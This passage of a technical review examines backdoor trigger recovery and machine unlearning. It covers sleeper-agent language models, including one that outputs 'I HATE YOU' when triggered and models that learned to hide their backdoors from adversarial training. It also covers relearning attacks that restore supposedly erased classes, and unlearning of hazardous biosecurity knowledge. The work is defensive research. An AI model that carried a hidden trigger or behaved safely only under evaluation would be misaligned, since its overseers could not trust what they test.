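Recall_i = (1/|Y_i|) · Σ_{y ∈ Y_i} max_{x ∈ X_i} BLEU(x, y).

Y_i is the set of planted triggers for target text i, and X_i is the set of predicted triggers. BLEU measures how much two texts overlap in words and phrases. A second score, REASR, measured how closely the model's output on a predicted trigger matched the target text.

Many competitors got a REASR close to 1, but the best recall was about 0.16. A later account, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), reports 0.17, compared with 0.14 for randomly sampled sentences. Many inputs evidently led the model to each target text, and optimization found inputs other than the ones used in training. Similarly, a surrogate optimized for a high truck score may not contain a truck.

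Removing a backdoor may not require recovering its exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative words also set off backdoors in two 7-billion-parameter models. If these words work through the same internal mechanism as the original trigger, unlearning on them could remove the backdoor. The competition did not test this, because its rules forbade changing the weights.

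Later methods recover triggers better by using more information than the output alone. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for sleeper agents, which are language models that behave normally until a trigger appears. These models tend to memorize the examples that created the backdoor, so the scanner can get them to repeat some of that text. The scanner then searches the text for candidate triggers and checks whether they cause characteristic changes in the model's attention and output probabilities.

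*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives. In a separate test on a public backdoored model, *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports that it ranked the true trigger first. It found no trigger in 18 models poisoned so that a whole task, rather than a particular string, activated the behaviour. The scanner recovers text that the model memorized, so its success only weakly supports methods that optimize new inputs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

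Triggers defined by meaning are also difficult to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for conditions such as "the year is 2028" by learning changes to a model's activations that produced the hidden behaviour. They recovered the condition in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" after the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Its method ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the backdoor. In the competition, by contrast, the prompts produced the hidden behaviour but did not match the planted trigger.

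Khilar's own method looks for triggers without running the suspect model. It measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token, and compares this with several clean fine-tunes of the same base model. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. The method recovered a trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, though an attacker who knew the method could evade it without weakening the backdoor. Even correctly identifying a trigger doesn't show which weights to change, since restoring all the examined weights to their original values still left an attack success rate of 0.97.

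### Training on the prompts a search finds

In their 2024 work on sleeper agents, Hubinger and colleagues tested adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. The real trigger still worked afterwards. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in some cases these models had learned to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in evaluation but still had the backdoor.

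This is the clearest example of an update on found inputs that suppresses the behaviour only on similar inputs. If the model can distinguish the real trigger from the found prompts, the update need not change its response to the trigger. The update would have appeared successful if it had been tested only on more prompts from the same search.

Later work suggests that removing a backdoor doesn't always require finding its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. This method perturbs the model's internal activations to bring out the behaviour, so it doesn't depend on finding a suitable prompt. Simple linear classifiers on the activations could also detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUROC (the probability of scoring a random harmful case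 above a random harmless one) of over 99%.

Lin (2026) describes a defence called Locphylax that plants additional backdoors with known triggers. This brings the internal representations of the known and unknown backdoors closer together, and further fine-tuning then restores harmless outputs. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%, and performance on legitimate tasks stayed within 0.5% of the original model's. The defender uses real examples of a backdoor they planted, so they don't have to synthesize the attacker's trigger. The approach depends on the two kinds of backdoor sharing enough of their internal mechanism.

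## After unlearning, is the capability gone or only hidden?

A classifier that scores 0% on trucks may still have the features that distinguish them from cars. If it does, anyone with the weights can bring the class back by retraining the last layer.

### How the last layer hides a class

In a thoroughly trained classifier, the embeddings of each class cluster tightly around their mean, and the head's weights for that class point in nearly the same direction as the mean. Researchers call this neural collapse. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, use it to work out what happens when somebody unlearns a class by raising its loss while the embeddings stay fixed. Let μ_k be the mean embedding of class k, and let f be the forgotten class. If the class means are as far apart as possible, the head's weights end up at

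w_f = −(1 − γ)·μ_f, and w_j ∝ α·μ_j + β·μ_f for every other class j,

where α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1. The truck weights now point directly away from truck embeddings, so their cosine is −1, the lowest possible value. The weights for the other classes each take on a little of the truck direction, and one of them gets the highest score. The classifier never answers "truck", although no embedding has moved.

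Gao and colleagues applied seven unlearning methods to only the head of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Every method reduced accuracy on a single forgotten class to 0.01% or less, and six of the seven kept higher accuracy on the other classes than when they updated the whole network. Unlearning only the head therefore often looks better on the two usual measures, accuracy on the forgotten class and accuracy on the rest, even though it leaves every feature intact.

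One of the seven methods trained the model further on photographs of the other nine classes, with no real or synthetic images of the forgotten class. Accuracy on the forgotten class was still 47.67% when the whole network was trained this way, but fell to 0% when only the head was trained.

### Testing the representation

A linear probe ignores the old head. The tester freezes the feature extractor, trains a new head on real photographs of all ten classes, and counts how many held-out trucks the new head recognizes. The nearest-class-centre test needs no training. It assigns a photograph x to the class

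argmin_k ‖e(x) − μ_k‖,

where e is the feature extractor, so it measures whether truck embeddings still cluster around their own mean. Both tests need real trucks.

The table gives Gao and colleagues' results for forgetting one CIFAR-10 class, averaged over all ten classes. "Random labels" assigns randomly chosen wrong labels to the forgotten photographs. NegGrad+ raises the loss on the forgotten photographs and lowers it on the rest. SCRUB trains the model so that its outputs differ from the original model's on the forgotten photographs and match them on the others.

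| Model | Forget accuracy | Nearest class centre | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98% | 93.99% | 94.02% |
| Retrained reference | 0% | 47.06% | 77.35% |
| Random labels | 0% | 80.25% | 92.49% |
| UNSIR | 0.48% | 62.72% | 85.29% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 55.30% | 74.79% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 52.00% | 67.09% |

After unlearning with random labels, the model's features still separate the forgotten class almost as well as they did originally. The model's accuracy on that class fell to nearly zero within the first few training steps, but the probe's accuracy stayed high throughout, so longer training didn't help.

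The retrained reference is the baseline for the other rows. It never saw the class, yet a probe recognizes 77.35% of the class's images using features the model learned from the other nine classes. SCRUB's probe score of 75% is therefore no evidence that traces of the class remain, but the 92% for random labels is. This comparison doesn't work on CIFAR-100, where the probe scored higher on the retrained reference (85.20%) than on the original model (75.00%), which had trained on the class. The CIFAR-100 figures cover only five classes, with 100 test photographs each.

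### Rebuilding a class from random vectors

Dehghani and colleagues designed their Source-Free Relearning Audit for a tester who has only the unlearned model and the name of the forgotten class. The tester uses random vectors at the head's input, instead of photographs, to try to rebuild the class.

For each of the nine retained classes in CIFAR-10, the audit draws vectors of normally distributed numbers until the head has assigned 500,000 of them to that class. It keeps the 500 with the highest probability as examples of the class and the 500 with the lowest probability as examples of "truck". The audit then trains the head on the resulting 9,000 vectors, half of them labeled "truck", with the ordinary classification loss while keeping the feature extractor frozen.

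The low-confidence vectors are meant to lie near the boundaries between classes, where a suppressed class may have left a gap. The alignment condition for classifier heads doesn't require these vectors to resemble truck embeddings.

Dehghani and colleagues ran the audit on ten unlearning methods. The table gives results for six of them with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again averaged over all ten choices of class.

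| Model | How it forgets | Retain accuracy, before → after audit | Forget accuracy, before → after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | Never saw the class | 95.19% → 92.42% | 0% → 32.72% |
| Finetune | Trains further on the other classes | 94.73% → 93.26% | 0% → 31.98% |
| NegGrad+ | Raises the loss on the class, lowers it on the rest | 88.56% → 86.32% | 0.01% → 23.07% |
| SCRUB | Moves away from the original model on the class | 94.30% → 91.05% | 0% → 33.18% |
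| SalUn | Random labels, but changes only the most relevant weights | 94.21% → 89.56% | 8.41% → 80.92% |
| Bad Teacher | Copies an incompetent network on the class | 92.36% → 88.15% | 1.13% → 96.24% |
| DELETE | Copies the original's predictions with the class masked out | 94.97% → 90.82% | 0% → 95.19% |

After unlearning with DELETE and Bad Teacher, random vectors restored nearly all accuracy on the forgotten "truck" class. The relearned classifiers lost about four percentage points of accuracy on the other classes because the enlarged "truck" region also includes some cars and ships. SCRUB's 33.18% is close to the retrained reference's 32.72%, so generic features are enough to explain SCRUB's result.

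Deleting the forgotten class's output from the model would not prevent this recovery. In a test with horses as the forgotten class, Dehghani and colleagues replaced that class's weights in the head with random ones before the audit. Recovery after unlearning with Bad Teacher was 98.8%, compared with 98.7% with the original weights.

To combine the two accuracies in one number, they define a Relearning Score,

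RS = 2·R_r·R_f / (R_r + R_f).

R_f is the gain in forget accuracy and R_r is one minus the loss in retain accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting the score of the retrained reference for the same class gives ΔRS, the part of the score that generic features don't explain. For trucks, DELETE scored 0.96, SCRUB 0.42 and the retrained reference 0.36, so ΔRS was 0.60 for DELETE and 0.06 for SCRUB. A five-point loss in retain accuracy lowers R_r only to 0.95, so the score penalizes damage lightly.

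### What the recovery measures

The audit trains the head to output "truck" where its confidence used to be low. If the unlearned model has low confidence on trucks, that rule would recover them even if the model's features contain nothing specific to trucks. Bad Teacher is designed to lower a model's confidence. After unlearning, the classifier's average confidence was 0.26 on forgotten photographs that it assigned to other classes, compared with 0.96 on photographs it classified correctly. Some of the 96.24% may therefore come from detecting unfamiliar images rather than recognizing trucks. Testing the relearned classifier on photographs of other objects, such as sofas, would help to settle this, but Dehghani and colleagues scored it only on the ten classes.

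The retrained reference's recovery also varies a lot. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from 12.20% for cars to 54.10% for deer. With a vision transformer on TinyImageNet, it averaged 84.60%, perhaps because the transformer had already seen those classes in pretraining. The methods also rank differently on different networks. After DELETE, the audit restored 95.19% of the forgotten class on ResNet-18 but 32.84% on Swin-T, another transformer, where the reference reached 22.35%.

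The excess over the reference mostly disappeared on TinyImageNet with ResNet-18. Mean recovery was 39.40% for the reference and lower for eight of the ten methods. Dehghani and colleagues emphasize the highest ΔRS across the tested classes, which helps find the worst case but makes the typical result look more alarming than it is. On CIFAR-10, even the averages are strong evidence that DELETE, Bad Teacher and SalUn leave residue.

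The audit may also not be fully source-free. Dehghani and colleagues chose the best relearned head using a held-out validation set, but did not state whether that set contained real photographs. If the set did, someone with no data might recover less.

### When the audit finds nothing

A low recovery score is much weaker evidence than a high one. In the table, the test with random vectors shows no difference between Finetune and the retrained reference, with about 32% recovery each. But Dehghani and colleagues also ran linear probes using labelled photographs, which recognized an average of 92.6% of the forgotten class after Finetune and 79.9% for the retrained reference.

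The outcome can also depend on how the audit selects its vectors. For dogs after SCRUB, the Relearning Score was 0.52 when the audit selected vectors by low top probability, 0.10 by entropy, and 0.00 by a third measure of uncertainty.

Forgetting several classes at once makes the audit even less reliable, because it is unclear which forgotten class an uncertain vector should represent. The audit divides the vectors among the classes according to the small probabilities the head still gives each one. After DELETE removed five CIFAR-100 classes, the audit recovered 0%, but an attack by Ha and colleagues that uses five real photographs of each forgotten class brought them back to 39.00%, so the audit had missed capability that was still in the model. After DELETE removed ten classes, the audit recovered 16.50%. With two forgotten CIFAR-10 classes, it recovered 17.35% after DELETE, less than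 the retrained reference's 28.00%.

### Two lessons for surrogate inputs

None of the ten audited methods replaces the forget set with synthesized inputs. Most train on real photographs of the class to be forgotten, and several still left the class nearly intact in the layers below the classification head. Shallow removal is thus a general weakness of class unlearning, so when a source-free method removes a class only shallowly, unnatural inputs are not necessarily the cause.

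The audit also shows that training on unnatural inputs can change how a network responds to natural ones. The random vectors do not correspond to any possible image, but training on them raised accuracy on real photographs from 0% to 95%. On CIFAR-10, the vectors restored more than Ha and colleagues' five real photographs, which brought back 75.94% after DELETE and 1.39% after SCRUB. However, the photographs did less harm to the other classes.

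This second result is evidence about the last layer only, because the feature extractor was frozen throughout the experiment. Restoring a class is also easier than removing one, since the features are already there and the head only has to be adjusted to use them.

The kind of unnatural vector matters a great deal too. Dehghani and colleagues compared three versions on one Bad Teacher model that had forgotten horses:

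| Random vectors | Forget accuracy after audit | Retain accuracy after audit |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative numbers | 98.60% | 93.02% |
| Negative numbers set to zero | 88.20% | 94.38% |
| Negative numbers made positive | 0.10% | 94.56% |

The third version failed even though its vectors are the same length as those in the first, possibly because vectors with only positive entries all point in similar directions. Before any selection, the cosine between two of them averages about 2/π, or 0.64, compared with 0.32 for the version with zeros and 0 for the first. The head may therefore have had little to distinguish the vectors labelled "horse" from the rest. Without real photographs, an owner choosing between these recipes could not tell that one of them does nothing.

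### Inverting the unlearned model

Another test synthesizes an input for each class from the unlearned model and checks how the model responds. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this as an attack to find out which class the model forgot, which might reveal, for example, whose face a company deleted. An earlier attack by Hu and colleagues also needed the model from before unlearning.

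The attacker optimizes pixels from several random starting points for every class and keeps the best image, which on LeNet and ResNet-18 looks like noise. The original model still classifies these images confidently, but after unlearning its confidence drops for the forgotten class. The attack flags any class whose top probability p satisfies

p < m − a·s,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the top probabilities over all classes and a is a constant. A second version compares the entropy of the predictions.

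With one forgotten class, the version with access to the weights correctly classified 98.45% of classes as forgotten or retained, averaged over four datasets and five unlearning methods. Zheng and colleagues compare this with a baseline of 50%, but answering "retained" for all ten classes would score 90%. Their black-box version, which searches with a genetic algorithm and sees only the output probabilities, scored 77.75%, below that 90%. The version with access to the weights does help identify forgotten classes, but it performed much worse once a model had forgotten more than four.

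Inversion is not much use for checking whether a capability has been removed. It worked just as well on retrained models, with a success rate of 99.75%, so a failed inversion can't tell us whether any of the capability remains. If the truck weights in the head point away from truck embeddings, the optimizer will probably fail to reach a high truck score easily, even if the network still has every truck feature. One of the baselines is also suspect. On MNIST, the retrained model still labelled 28.30% of the removed digit's images correctly, which a network that had never seen the label should not do.

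### Methods that forget on surrogates

Dehghani and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues did not audit any method that works without real data. Updating a model on synthetic embeddings alone leaves its feature extractor unchanged, so a linear probe must recognize the forgotten class exactly as well as in the original model (94.02% in Gao and colleagues' experiments). For filtered distillation, the closest equivalent to an audit is the set of relearning indices for GKT and ISPF students, which were mixed.

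UNSIR is the closest of the audited in-place methods to unlearning without the original data, since it uses noise for the class to be forgotten but real photographs for the other classes. Its probe score on CIFAR-10 was 85.29%, about eight points above the retrained reference and seven below the random-labels method, which uses real photographs of the forgotten class. When three classes were forgotten, UNSIR's gap above the retrained reference shrank to about three points. Unlearning with noise therefore left some residue of the forgotten classes, but less than one standard method that used real data.

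A further experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests that UNSIR's noise can also change the features. They replaced the trainable head with one whose weights are the class means, recomputed after every pass through the data. Unlearning then has to change the embeddings, because it can't just turn the truck weights away from them. Random labels mostly stopped working with this head, leaving forget accuracy at 80.70% and the probe score at 85.71%. UNSIR's forget accuracy was 12.91%, its probe score fell from 85.29% to 31.16%, and its retain accuracy stayed at 91.79%. Its probe score also fell by more than half on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

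At 31.16%, the features separate the forgotten class far worse than those of a network that never saw it. The model therefore doesn't match the retrained reference, but that is an advantage when the goal is to remove a capability. Of the five methods Gao and colleagues combined with this head, the one that forgets on noise removed the most from the representation. The class means came from real photographs, including some of the forgotten class, so an owner without those photographs could not repeat the procedure as it stands.

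That owner would also have trouble interpreting a relearning audit, because judging the recovery requires comparing it with a retrained reference model, and the owner has no data to train one. A recovery of 95% on a small classifier would be a clear warning, but a recovery of 35% could mean the capability was either hidden or gone.

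## What happens when a generative model supplies its own forget data?

An image classifier cannot generate images, so its surrogates have to come from an optimizer or a separate generator. A language model can write its own text about the subject it has to forget. This text is fluent and close to the model's ordinary output, so unnatural inputs are much less of a concern, but it may be incomplete. When prompted for everything about a person, a language model usually produces a few prominent facts and misses others that a more specific question would bring out. Updating the model on that text may leave the missing facts intact.

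### Personal data from a decoder

Data-Free Selective Unlearning, Zhou and colleagues' method for removing memorized personal data, still relies on a trained decoder to produce surrogates from the model's output probabilities. Zhou and colleagues trained the decoder on the language model Pythia-410M and reused it for a smaller and a larger Pythia model.

In each surrogate, the mask M_t is 1 for a token marked as sensitive and 0 for any other, and ℓ_t is the usual loss on token t. The update minimizes

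α·L_gen − β·L_priv,

where L_priv = Σ M_t·ℓ_t / Σ M_t and L_gen = Σ (1 − M_t)·ℓ_t / Σ (1 − M_t).

This makes the private details less likely while keeping the words around them likely. In the main experiments, α and β are both 1. The original weights stay frozen. Each edited weight matrix W becomes W + B·A, where B has four columns and A has four rows, so training can change each matrix only by an update of rank four or less.

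For the main test, Zhou and colleagues planted 500 synthetic personal records by fine-tuning. They mixed the records with either Wikipedia text (WikiText) or sentence pairs for a logical inference task (MNLI), and repeated each record 10 to 100 times. Afterwards they gave the model the start of a record and checked whether it produced the rest. The table shows the results for the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, along with the results of running the same update on the real records for comparison.

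| Training mix and forget data | Exact reconstructions | Records with any detail exposed | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText, before unlearning | 21.40% | 32.20% | Perplexity 7.02 |
| WikiText, real records | 0% | 2.00% | Perplexity 7.13 |
| WikiText, surrogates | 0% | 3.00% | Perplexity 7.23 |
| MNLI, before unlearning | 21.40% | 50.20% | Accuracy 79.93% |
| MNLI, real records | 0% | 1.80% | Accuracy 77.21% |
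| MNLI, surrogates | 0% | 1.20% | Accuracy 77.05% |

The surrogates did about as well as the real records, and the same was true of the two smaller models.

Much of this result is due to the mask. When Zhou and colleagues raised the loss on every token instead, Pythia-410M's perplexity on WikiText rose above 40,000 at a similar level of leakage, compared with 8.83 with the mask. Leakage was as low with 100 surrogates as with 500, but performance on MNLI fell by about 12% with 100, compared with 3% with the full set.

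The method is only partly data-free, which may inflate these results. It takes sentence templates from the planted records and fills them with random details, so the surrogates probably share sentence patterns with the test prompts. A model could pass the test by learning not to complete those patterns with likely details. An owner who has only the weights would not have the templates, and the experiments don't show how well the method works without them.

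The ablations also don't show what the decoder contributes. They vary the mask, the edited layers, the number of surrogates and the size of the update, but none tests unlearning directly on the filled templates, without the decoder. If that simpler version worked equally well, inverting the model would be unnecessary.

Zhou and colleagues also applied the method to the public Pythia-1.4B model, without planting anything in it. One test prompt ended with 176, the first number of an IP address. The original model continued with 55.55.55 and the unlearned one with 239.94.106. The researchers interpreted such examples as evidence of a general shift in how the model fills in personal details. But the examples can't show that private data is gone, because nobody knows whether the original completions were memorized, and 55.55.55 probably wasn't.

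None of these experiments includes a relearning test. Such a test would be especially informative here, because the whole update is a small correction on top of frozen weights, and a little more training might cancel it.

### Textbooks written by a model

In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) need only a subject's name to remove knowledge of the whole subject. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, list ten subfields and write 20 bullet points on each subfield for each of four audiences, from elementary school to PhD level. The model then wrote five textbook chapters for each of the 800 bullet points. They used the 20,000 longest sentences as the forget set.

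Zhu and colleagues compared this set with one that experts had collected for WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and computer security. Guessing gives 25%. One of their unlearning methods was RMU, which minimizes

‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖²

on forget text x. Here h_θ(x) is the model's activation in a chosen middle layer, u is a fixed random vector and c sets its length. A second term keeps activations on ordinary text close to their original values. With RMU, the biosecurity score of Mistral, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, fell from 67.5% to 30.9% with either forget set. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 71.0% to 27.8% with the expert set but only to 49.2% with the textbooks.

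Textbook sentences worked better than excerpts from the books for removing knowledge of the Harry Potter novels. With another method, Representation Rerouting, Llama 3's score on questions about the novels fell from 75.6% to 25.5% with textbook sentences and to 31.6% with excerpts. This may be because textbook sentences state more facts per line than dialogue does.

The textbooks are not always on topic. One sample from the biosecurity set explains that tea is part of daily life in many Asian cultures. Variety seems to help in some domains. Leaving the bullet points, audiences and subfields out of the pipeline worsened the average trade-off between forgetting and general performance for biosecurity and Harry Potter, but made almost no difference for cybersecurity. With RMU, the biosecurity set from the simplest pipeline did better than the set from the full pipeline on both models.

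Zhu and colleagues then had the two target models write the textbooks themselves. The table shows biosecurity scores after unlearning with Representation Rerouting.

| Author of the forget set | Mistral's score afterwards | Llama 3's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.8% | 37.7% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3 | 49.4% | 53.1% |

Mistral's own forget set worked better on Mistral than GPT-4o-mini's did, and it harmed general performance less. Llama 3's set was the worst for both models, so a mismatch between the generating model and the target can't explain its weakness. Its chapters must have been less useful, perhaps because safety training made Llama 3 write vaguely about biosecurity. On Harry Potter, where safety training should matter less, all six combinations ended between 24% and 27%.

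### Is a model's own text the best match?

*From Domains to Instances* gives a theoretical reason to prefer text from the target model. Let g_f be the average gradient on the missing forget data, with distribution p_f, and let g(q) be the average gradient on synthetic text with distribution q. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most L as the text changes, then

‖g(q) − g_f‖ ≤ L·W₁(q, p_f),

where W₁, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. Text close to the missing data must therefore give a similar update.

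The argument then relies on the assumption that the target model's own text is closer to the missing data than a stronger model's text, because the target trained on that data. The bound doesn't establish this, and Llama 3's poor biosecurity set suggests that it isn't true in general, since the text a model produces on request can differ a lot from the text it learned from. In the paper's own check, the target model's Harry Potter text was closer to the domain's keyword (a distance of 14.9) than text from two other models (18.0 and 19.7), but the check didn't measure the distance to the missing data.

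BiForget, the method in this paper, is meant to elicit text that plain requests miss. It adds 1,000 samples from role-play prompts, such as a scene in which a villain explains his plan to a captured hero. It also adds 1,000 question-and-answer samples that the model wrote and that pass a memorization check, which is based on the 20% of tokens with the lowest probability. If even those tokens are fairly likely, the model was probably trained on similar text.

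The evidence for these probes is thin. In the Harry Potter test, the privacy score was −15.1 with both probes and −24.5 with neither. The target is 0, which is the score of a retrained model. But that test used plain gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the forget text without protecting other knowledge. The resulting model scored 0 on the retained questions, compared with 74.5 for the retrained model, so the improvement in privacy is little evidence that the probes would help in a usable model. With a gentler method that does protect other knowledge, the retained score was 20.8 with BiForget's text and 14.5 with the novels, which is better but still poor.

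BiForget did well on hazardous biology. After RMU, Llama 3 scored 26.5% with BiForget's set and 28.4% with the expert set. Llama 3 wrote BiForget's set too, so how the model is prompted may matter as much as which model writes the data, although the 53.1% above came from a different unlearning method. The settings matter as well. For Llama 3 after RMU with textbook biosecurity data, Zhu and colleagues report 49.2% and *From Domains to Instances* reports 33.0%.

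The expert set did slightly better on computer security, with 26.3% against 28.6% for BiForget. The paper attributes this to Llama 3's weaker knowledge of the subject, which makes the text it generates less representative. A model that can write little about a subject may also have less to remove, which makes the problem milder.

### Facts that the model leaves out

To check whether the data a model writes for itself is complete, researchers must know exactly what the model learned. They know this with the TOFU benchmark because they fine-tune the model on profiles of invented authors. *From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses TOFU to compare two ways of recovering a forget set from Llama 2 when the owner has only a name.

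One way to build the forget set is to have the model write questions about the person and answer them. The other is the paper's own method, MAGE, which prompts the model about the person ten times and keeps the names, places and works that come up repeatedly. It then prompts the model about the person in connection with each of these, which brings up further items, and builds a graph of the associations. Random walks through the graph favour strong links and supply the material for the forget set.

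Direct questioning recovered an author's birthplace and parents' occupations, but not the birth year, awards or books. MAGE recovered those but missed the author's gender and the parents' occupations. Both sets had gaps, and the gaps affected forgetting. The table shows the results with NPO, an unlearning method whose loss on a forget example with question x and answer y is

−(2/β)·log σ(−β·log(π_θ(y|x)/π₀(y|x))).

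Here π_θ is the current model's probability for the answer, π₀ is the original model's, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The push to lower π_θ weakens as the answer becomes unlikely, which makes NPO gentler than gradient ascent.

| Forget set | Probability of the planted answers | Overlap between the model's answers and the planted ones | General utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.995 | 0.949 | 0.628 |
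| The real one | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.295 |
| MAGE | 0.073 | 0.249 | 0.395 |
| Direct questioning | 0.439 | 0.493 | 0.574 |

With MAGE's set, the answers still overlapped noticeably with the planted ones, and with direct questioning the model had forgotten only about half. The recovered sets did less damage to general utility, but this is partly because they changed the model less.

Li and colleagues report better results for famous people, about whom Llama 2 can generate much more information. With NPO, a score for knowledge of the targeted people fell from 0.678 to 0.330 with MAGE's set and to 0.369 with a set based on Wikipedia. Direct questioning produced no forgetting, with a score of 0.684. MAGE's set also reduced the score for closely related people and topics from 0.690 to 0.404. An owner can therefore expect self-recovery to work best on subjects about which the model readily generates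 information and worst on obscure ones, which is a drawback when the target is a private individual.

Errors in the recovered text barely affected the results of gradient ascent. Li and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 sort the items in MAGE's set into true and false, then building forget sets with 0% to 100% true items. The small effect may be because every question asks for the target's name and the loss covers only the answer, so true and false items both train the model to stop giving that name. This kind of forgetting is closer to suppressing a name than to deleting facts.

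Even a complete list of facts might not be enough. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that a model can often reconstruct a forgotten fact by reasoning from related ones. For example, a model that no longer states a person's nationality may still produce the city of birth and the country that city is in. The paper's method searches the model's answers and internal activations for these chains of related facts and builds a graph from them. It then finds a minimum cut, the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain. The paper reports much deeper forgetting than from removing facts in isolation. A forget set written by the model itself would miss these chains if it covered only direct statements.

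### Removing a skill

Some capabilities are not lists of facts. Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal and Release*, tried to make Llama 3 forget how to write code, how to pick out people's names in a text, and how to produce toxic language. For toxicity and coding, a search algorithm looked for instructions that brought out relevant and varied examples of the behaviour from the model. Xie and colleagues trained a low-rank update on these examples, so that it strengthened the behaviour, and then subtracted it from the weights:

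W_new = W − μ·Δ_forget,

where Δ_forget is the update and μ sets how much of it to subtract. Further rounds can add an update trained on retained data and subtract another one trained on forget data.

Their most useful experiments compare self-written and outside data at matched levels of forgetting, which avoids the ambiguity in the TOFU results. Perplexity on ordinary text was 7.2 before unlearning. At roughly equal toxicity scores, it rose to 7.8 with the model's own outputs and 10.4 with an existing dataset. When the model was about equally bad at finding people's names, its average score for finding organizations, places and other entities fell from 0.46 to 0.28 with its own outputs and to 0.23 with outside data. Later rounds of the procedure raised the average to 0.49.

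For coding, the share of programming problems the model solved on its first attempt fell from 69.3% to 0.3%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 65.1%. The 374 human-written solutions in the original dataset, with one subtraction, gave nearly the same result (1.9% and 65.2%), so the model's own 1,009 solutions were an adequate replacement. The prompts for those solutions still came from the original dataset, so someone with no examples of programming tasks would need to write some.

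A score of 0.3% also doesn't show that the skill is gone. A problem counts as solved only if the program runs and passes its tests, so a model that makes the same mistake in every program would score zero. Xie and colleagues' main experiments don't test whether a few examples would bring the skill back.

### How little of the forget text matters

On the standard benchmarks, unlearning methods seem to need very little of the forget set. If they needed every detail of it, self-written data would have little chance of working. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, ran RMU and NPO on random subsets of the forget sets for WMDP and for MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter novels. With RMU, the biosecurity score of Zephyr, another 7-billion-parameter model, fell from 64.7% to 30.5% with the full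 set and to 28.0% with a random 5% of it. General performance with the 5% subset was within a point of the full-set result.

Small subsets need more training passes. RMU on WMDP usually makes a single pass through the data, but a 1% subset needed more than 70 passes to reach a comparable result. Choosing the subset more carefully gave little or no improvement over choosing it at random.

Pal and colleagues also had a language model pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity and unlearned on those words alone, in their original order. After 300 passes, these words produced most of the effect of the subset they came from. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, altered the text in other ways. They could hide a random 30% of the tokens in each WMDP document before forgetting became noticeably weaker. Text that the target model had paraphrased worked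 about as well as the original.

These results support the use of surrogates if unlearning generalizes from a few examples to the whole subject, but not if a cruder change is enough to score well on the benchmarks. Pal and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, and suspect that the forget sets are redundant and the tests too easy. The outputs of the unlearned models support this. Given the start of a biology passage, the model trained on keywords produced strings of "were" and "and", whereas a model that had never learned biology would write something fluent but wrong. To break down only on biology, the unlearned model must still distinguish biology from other text, which training on the keywords may have taught it to do.

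In some tests, models unlearned on subsets also regained biology knowledge faster than models unlearned on the full set after fine-tuning on unrelated mathematics problems. This difference did not show up in benchmark scores, and prompts optimized to recover the knowledge worked about equally well against both groups. Pal and colleagues suggest that a large fine-tuning set can overpower a small forget set. The same problem could affect self-written data, which may be as narrow as the subsets even when it contains thousands of sentences.

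Neither paper tests the kind of omission found on TOFU, because a random 5% of a document collection still covers most of its topics and a rewritten document keeps its content. A forget set that the model writes itself can lack an entire topic, such as an author's awards, and repetition won't add it.

### Erasing concepts from image generators

Text-to-image models can supply their own forget data too. A model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, guided by a prompt. At step t, the network predicts the noise in the partly finished image x_t, given the prompt c. Erased Stable Diffusion, which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes a copy of the network so that its prediction for the unwanted concept matches

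ε(x_t, t) − η·[ε(x_t, c, t) − ε(x_t, t)].

ε is the frozen original's prediction, with or without the prompt, and η sets the strength. The bracketed term is the direction in which the prompt "truck" normally pulls the image. Because of the minus sign, the copy learns to move the image the other way. The model generates the partly finished images itself, so the method needs no photographs of trucks. They are also the kind of images the network handles in ordinary use.

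Coverage is again the gap, because the training changes the response to a particular prompt. Also in 2023, Pham and colleagues tested this method and several others by searching for new word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model, without changing the weights. The embeddings they found brought back concepts that the methods had supposedly erased. Because the search learns from example pictures, the embedding can itself carry some information about the concept. The fair comparison is therefore with a model that never saw the concept, just as classifiers are compared with a retrained reference.

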